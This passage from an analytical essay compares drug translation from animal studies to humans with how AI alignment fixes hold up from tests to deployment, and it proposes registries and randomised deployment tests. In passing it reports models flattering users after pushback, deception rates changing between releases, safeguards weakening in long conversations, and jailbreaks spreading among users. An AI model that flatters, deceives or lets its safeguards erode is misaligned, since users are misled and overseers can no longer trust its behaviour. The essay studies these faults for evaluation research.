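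- A virus designed to attack cancer made 80% to 100% of tumours regress in animals, but between none and 24% in people. By the same division as the retained share, at most 0.30 of the effect carried over. The more rigorous studies found smaller effects.

A review of 37 stroke treatments found that the measured benefit shrank from animal studies to early human trials and again in Phase III. Its explanations included animal studies without randomisation or blinding, outcomes that differed between animals and people, and studies that were too small. An AI developer can easily fix two of these problems by hiding from graders which version wrote each answer and by running a larger test.

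### Adoption of published alignment methods

The closest AI counterpart to the 5% figure is the share of published alignment methods that developers ever adopt, not the share of released fixes that hold up. Most of these methods start as a promising result on a limited set of models and tests, much as a treatment starts with a promising result in animals.

Medical researchers have made several counts of this kind. *Animal to human translation* describes one that followed 101 articles announcing promising treatments or preventive measures on the basis of animal data. Clinical trials tested 16 of these interventions, and 12 had a positive result. In another count, about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials. That share may be higher because the count covered only highly cited studies, and researchers are more likely to cite and pursue work that already looks successful.

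*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20% led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of the 83 drugs with enough information to classify, only three were new drugs approved for the condition tested in the animals, and 29 had approval for a different condition.

Alignment methods, like drugs, can be repurposed, which would make it harder to count how many are adopted. A method published as a way to make models honest might end up being used to filter training data, or a developer might use only part of it. To get a useful count, researchers would need to define adoption in advance, list every method published in a given year, and ask developers several years later which ones they had used in released models.

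Developers' announcements can't show what share of alignment methods reach a product. OpenAI's paper on safe-completion and Anthropic's on Constitutional Classifiers describe methods that the companies built for their own products, so a count dominated by such papers would make adoption look common. Methods from universities are probably adopted less often, and methods that a company tried and dropped might leave no public record. The 70% from OpenAI's forecasting study can't be used as an adoption rate either, because it doesn't measure how many methods never reached a product.

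### What predicts success

Evidence from human genetics is one of the better predictors of whether a drug will succeed. If people with a gene variant are more likely to have a disease, a drug that acts on the same biological mechanism has a better chance of working. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that genetic support more than doubled the approval rate when the responsible gene was clear. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimated that genetic support makes success 2.6 times as likely.

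Most genetically supported drugs still fail. Suppose a quarter of all drugs in trials have genetic support, and 10% of all drugs in trials win approval. If support multiplies the success rate by 2.6, about 19% of supported drugs would win approval, compared with 7% of the others.

Genetic evidence comes from people, so it doesn't have to be extrapolated from animals to humans. The equivalent for an alignment fix would be evidence from real conversations that shows what causes a fault. Anthropic found that Claude flattered users more often after they pushed back, but an experiment with live users would give stronger evidence that pushback is the cause.

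Minikel and colleagues also found that the advantage grew with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene, but hardly depended on the size of the gene's effect. If alignment fixes follow the same pattern, knowing the true cause of a fault would predict success better than a large gain on a test would. This is only a hypothesis, but a developer with records of many past fixes could check it.

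A second line of research concerns the tests themselves. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley ask why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though science and technology improved enormously. They argue that a test's predictive validity, meaning how well its results match outcomes in people, can matter more than the number of drug candidates a company tests.

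A simple model shows why. Suppose a developer tests *K* versions of a fix and releases the one with the highest score. If scores and real-world quality both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ, the average quality of the winner is

$$\rho\,\kappa_K$$

standard deviations above the average candidate, where κ is again the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the winner is 0.77 standard deviations better than average. Testing 100 candidates raises that to 1.25. Keeping ten candidates but improving the correlation to 0.8 raises it to 1.23, almost the same gain with a tenth of the candidates. If the correlation is zero, no number of candidates helps.

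AI developers can easily generate and score new versions, so they may be tempted to rely on testing many of them, which makes the correlation between test and production results especially important to know. For the ten test improvements in OpenAI's forecasting study, the correlation between the percentage fall on Challenging Prompts and the percentage fall in production is about 0.45. With only ten pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to above 0.8. The pairs also cover different behaviours across releases, whereas a developer choosing among versions of one fix needs to know how well the test ranks those versions.

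To measure how well a test predicts behavior in deployment, a developer would have to release several versions of a model to randomly chosen users and compare how often each showed the tested behavior in production with its test score. The developer could then repeat this for each test and drop those with little predictive value. It could also use the same records to find which conditions from controlled experiments, such as choosing prompts that earlier models had failed, predict that an improvement will shrink in deployment.

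### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers can withdraw a product far faster than drug regulators can. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within a week. For cancer drugs with accelerated approval, Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6. A developer can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence before release than a drug company, as long as it will notice a failure. Fast withdrawal helps little with faults like the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations, which OpenAI acknowledged only after more than two years.

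The constant revision of AI models is a bigger difficulty. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, so a trial that takes six years can still inform doctors. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months. GPT-5's lower rate of deception disappeared in GPT-5.1 and returned in GPT-5.2. Any estimate of how often alignment fixes hold up therefore needs to specify for how long.

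Most diseases also don't adapt to a treatment as quickly as attackers adapt to a safeguard. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but someone who discovers a jailbreak can share it with thousands of others the same day. Drug success rates are therefore a poor guide to how long jailbreak defences will last. They may be more useful for judging fixes for flattery or hallucination, which most users aren't trying to defeat.

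Medicine has better records than AI alignment. Wong and colleagues note that organisations tended to report only successful trials, especially before a 2007 US law required them to register trials publicly. Alignment fixes have no comparable registry, although OpenAI voluntarily registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4. A registry entry for a fix could state the target behaviour, the test, the expected improvement and the date by which the developer will publish how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, so that readers could see which results never appeared.

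Drug researchers also have a clear outcome to measure, whether the patient is alive, though they don't use it for every disease. In AACR's article, Cliff recommends emphasising survival for highly lethal cancers but giving more attention to quality of life for slower ones, where later treatments can affect how long patients live. Alignment has no equally clear outcome. For example, OpenAI and the Center for Countering Digital Hate can read the same chatbot answer about drugs and disagree about whether it is harmful.

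Finally, outside researchers can check drugs without the manufacturer's help. Naci and colleagues combined public trial results, FDA records and Medicare data to estimate who had benefited. The data had gaps, and the researchers had to use one insurer's claims to estimate which disease each patient was taking a drug for. Outsiders can't make a similar estimate for a chatbot, because the conversations are in the developer's private logs.

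Developers themselves can test whether a fix still works in deployment much more easily than drug companies can test a drug. They can randomly assign large numbers of users to an old or new version and often get results within days, whereas a confirmatory cancer trial takes years. Very rare faults need more data, but for common ones, time and expense are weak reasons not to run the test. Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but developers can still publish how often the faults occur.
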